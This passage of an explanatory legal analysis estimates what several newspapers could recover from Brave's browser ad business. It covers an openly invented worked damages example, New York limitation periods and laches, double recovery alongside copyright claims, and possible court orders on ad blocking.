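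Brave's ad revenue has probably grown since then. Its chief of ads, Jean-Paul Schmetz, told MediaPost that revenue from search ads rose fivefold in 2025, but without the starting amount, this doesn't show how much Brave earned. The browser had 109 million monthly users in February 2026, up from 80 million in January 2025, according to PPC Land. So the $26 million estimate is probably too low for 2026. The $100 million figure is certainly too high for early 2025 because it includes the API.

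### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented except the $26 million. Suppose that one newspaper's readers account for 0.5% of that revenue:

$26,000,000 × 0.005 = $130,000 a year

If Brave paid 70% of this to users, as it originally promised for notifications, it kept $39,000.

Now suppose that Brave's users open 5 million of the newspaper's pages a month. Each page has four ads, which would have sold for $5 per thousand showings:

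5,000,000 × 4 = 20,000,000 blocked ads a month

20,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $5 = $100,000 a month

The newspaper loses $1.2 million a year, which is about nine times Brave's revenue from those readers and 31 times what Brave keeps after paying users.

Most of the money the newspaper loses never reaches Brave, mainly because Brave blocks many ads but shows few of its own. A reader may open several articles, each with four blocked ads, before seeing one new-tab image.

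Brave's revenue per user suggests the gap isn't just a result of the invented numbers. News Corp says the browser had about 57 million monthly users in early 2023. Dividing $26 million among them gives about 46 cents per user for the year. At $5 per thousand showings, a newspaper earns 2 cents from a page with four ads, or 46 cents from 23 pages. If a Brave user read two such pages a month and would otherwise have seen the ads, the newspaper would lose more in a year than Brave earned from the average user across the web.

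Different assumptions would change Brave's gain from the newspaper's readers:

| Change to the example | Brave's yearly gain |
|---|---|
| None | $130,000 |
| Brave pays half of the revenue to users | $65,000 |
| Only 40% of the revenue depends on ad blocking | $52,000 |
| Brave's ad revenue is $50 million | $250,000 |
| Brave's ad revenue is $100 million | $500,000 |

Even the highest of these is less than half the newspaper's loss. If Brave's revenue were the original $26 million, the newspaper's readers would have to account for about 4.6% of it to match the loss, which seems a lot for one newspaper.

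The loss could also be smaller. If 60% of these page views came from people who would have blocked ads in another browser, the newspaper would lose $480,000 a year, still well above $130,000.

The 0.5% would be the hardest number to establish in a real case. Brave says it doesn't know what its users read, so the newspapers would probably need an expert to estimate their share of Brave users' browsing. A research company that records volunteers' browsing might have useful data. Brave would object that a newspaper's share of browsing isn't its share of revenue, since new-tab images don't depend on what people read.

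However, the newspapers could argue that browsing share understates their readers' value. Brave offers its managed service for search ads only in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany, PPC Land reports, and advertisers choose the countries where new-tab images appear. If American users bring in more ad money than average, a newspaper with mostly American readers might deserve a larger share.

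### How far back the newspapers can go

New York courts often allow three years to bring an unjust enrichment claim if the plaintiff wants money and six if it wants equitable relief. A ruling published by the New York courts applies this approach to unjust enrichment, and the New York Appellate Digest quotes *IDT* for the same approach to breach of fiduciary duty. The six-year limit comes from a state law, reproduced in Justia's *Actions to Be Commenced Within Six Years* (2021), that covers claims with no time limit of their own.

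The difference decided part of *Ingrami v. Rovner* (2007). The plaintiff had transferred money to the defendants in February 2001 and sued in June 2004. An appeals court held that the fraud claim was on time under the six-year limit. But it held that the unjust-enrichment claim fell under the three-year limit because the plaintiff wanted money.

Other rulings allow plaintiffs more time. In *Maya NY, LLC v. Hagler* (2013), an appeals court applied a six-year limit where the plaintiff had also claimed breach of contract on the same facts. A later appellate decision on FindLaw cites *Maya* for a six-year limit on unjust enrichment without mentioning that condition. The four newspapers haven't claimed breach of contract, but they can still rely on the later decision.

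A three-year limit still seems more likely, because the newspapers mainly want money. Calling that money disgorgement may not be enough to get the six-year limit. In a breach-of-trust case reproduced on Law.co, the plaintiffs asked for an accounting, a formal calculation of what the other side owed. The court applied the three-year limit because the plaintiffs wanted the accounting only to work out their damages.

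The newspapers sued on November 2, 2026. They could generally seek money Brave earned since November 2, 2023 under a three-year limit, or since November 2, 2020 under a six-year limit. The shorter limit would exclude all the revenue from 2022 and all but the last two months of 2023, so most of the $26 million in the worked example would be too old to claim. The newspapers would need Brave's accounts for the later years.

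These dates assume that Brave's conduct counts as a series of separate wrongs. Commercial Division Blog explains that the time limit runs from the wrongful act that gives the plaintiff a right to recover. Brave could argue that there was only one such act, when it combined ad blocking with its own ads. It launched notification ads in 2019, so even a six-year limit would have expired by the end of 2025. The newspapers have the better argument, because Brave blocks new ads and earns new revenue every day. But they would almost certainly be too late to recover money from any ads Brave replaced in 2016.

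The newspapers' delay could also hurt them if they asked for an equitable remedy. Brave could raise laches, a defence against plaintiffs who wait unreasonably long to sue and harm the defendant by the delay. The Times threatened to sue in April 2016 but waited more than ten years. In the meantime, Brave built an advertising business and paid users part of the revenue.

The ten-year gap makes that defence look stronger than it is. The 2016 letter was about a different plan, and the Daily News's owner at the time didn't sign it. The newspapers couldn't have sued over notifications until Brave began selling them in 2019, but newspapers that depend on advertising will struggle to explain why they then waited seven years.

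Equitable disgorgement might therefore help the newspapers avoid *E.J. Brooks* and qualify for the six-year limit, but it would expose them to a laches defense. It could also mean a judge decides the claim, although the newspapers have asked for jury trials.

### Avoiding double recovery

For copyright infringement, the newspapers can seek compensation for their losses, plus any profits Brave made from the copying that those losses don't already cover. Or they can ask for statutory damages, an amount per work within limits set by Congress. Novaknown reports that the Times cites up to $150,000 per article. In the worked example, that maximum for one article is more than Brave earned in a year from showing ads to all of one newspaper's readers. The newspapers would have to prove infringement, and the maximum applies only if it was wilful, but the copyright counts could be worth much more than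 the ad-blocking claim.

If the newspapers sought Brave's profits from copying, they might count some of the same money in both the copying claim and the ad-blocking claim. Brave shows search ads beside results from an index that allegedly contains the newspapers' articles. The newspapers could call the ad money profit from copying those articles. They could also argue that Brave earned it through ad blocking, because the blocking attracted users who then searched with Brave.

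Suppose Brave earned $10 from one of these ads. A court might award the newspapers some or all of the $10 under either claim, but it shouldn't award $20. In *E.J. Brooks*, the jury awarded $1.3 million on each of three claims, $3.9 million in total, although the judge had told it to base damages only on what Cambridge had saved. A judge in the Brave cases could avoid double counting by asking the jury to identify the source of each award, then removing any overlap.

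New-tab images and notifications are easier to separate from the copying, because Brave could show them without a search engine. Revenue from API sales falls under the copyright counts. The newspapers might do better to seek search-ad revenue under those counts too, because copyright law would require them to prove only the revenue connected to the infringement. Brave would have to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from factors other than the infringement.

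Other publishers may also seek part of Brave's income. News Corp is seeking Brave's profits as well as statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each infringement. Its claims cover different articles from the Times's, so a payment to News Corp wouldn't give the Times a double recovery. But two publishers' experts couldn't both be right if each attributed most of Brave's growth to their own client's articles.

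### What an order to stop would change

Rijo writes that the newspapers want a court order that "stops all of it". If the order covers ad blocking, it could be worth more to them than Brave's past ad revenue. In the worked example, the newspaper could regain up to $1.2 million a year, while Brave might lose very little if it had to change its blocking on only one site.

A court could order Brave to turn Shields off by default on the four newspapers' sites. But users could turn it back on, which would reduce the newspapers' gain. Turning Shields off would also let in trackers. If other publishers obtained similar orders, Brave could lose the feature that attracts many of its users.

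A narrower order could forbid Brave from showing notification ads while someone has one of the newspapers' pages open. Brave chooses these ads on the user's device, so the browser could probably check the page's address without reporting it to the company. The order would stop the ads that look most like an intrusion on the newspapers' pages, but it wouldn't bring the newspapers any ad income.

The judge could instead make Brave choose between blocking the newspapers' ads and selling ads shown to their readers. That would fit the newspapers' complaint best, since they object to Brave doing both. However, Brave might have to start tracking which users read which newspapers.

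Courts usually grant such orders only when money can't adequately repair the harm. Lost ad income is a financial harm, which counts against the newspapers, but they could argue that the loss is ongoing and hard to calculate. Section 230 would also be an obstacle to an order against ad blocking, because Brave would have to withdraw the kind of tool that the law protects. It would be less of an obstacle to an order about notifications, which Brave can stop showing without changing what Shields blocks.
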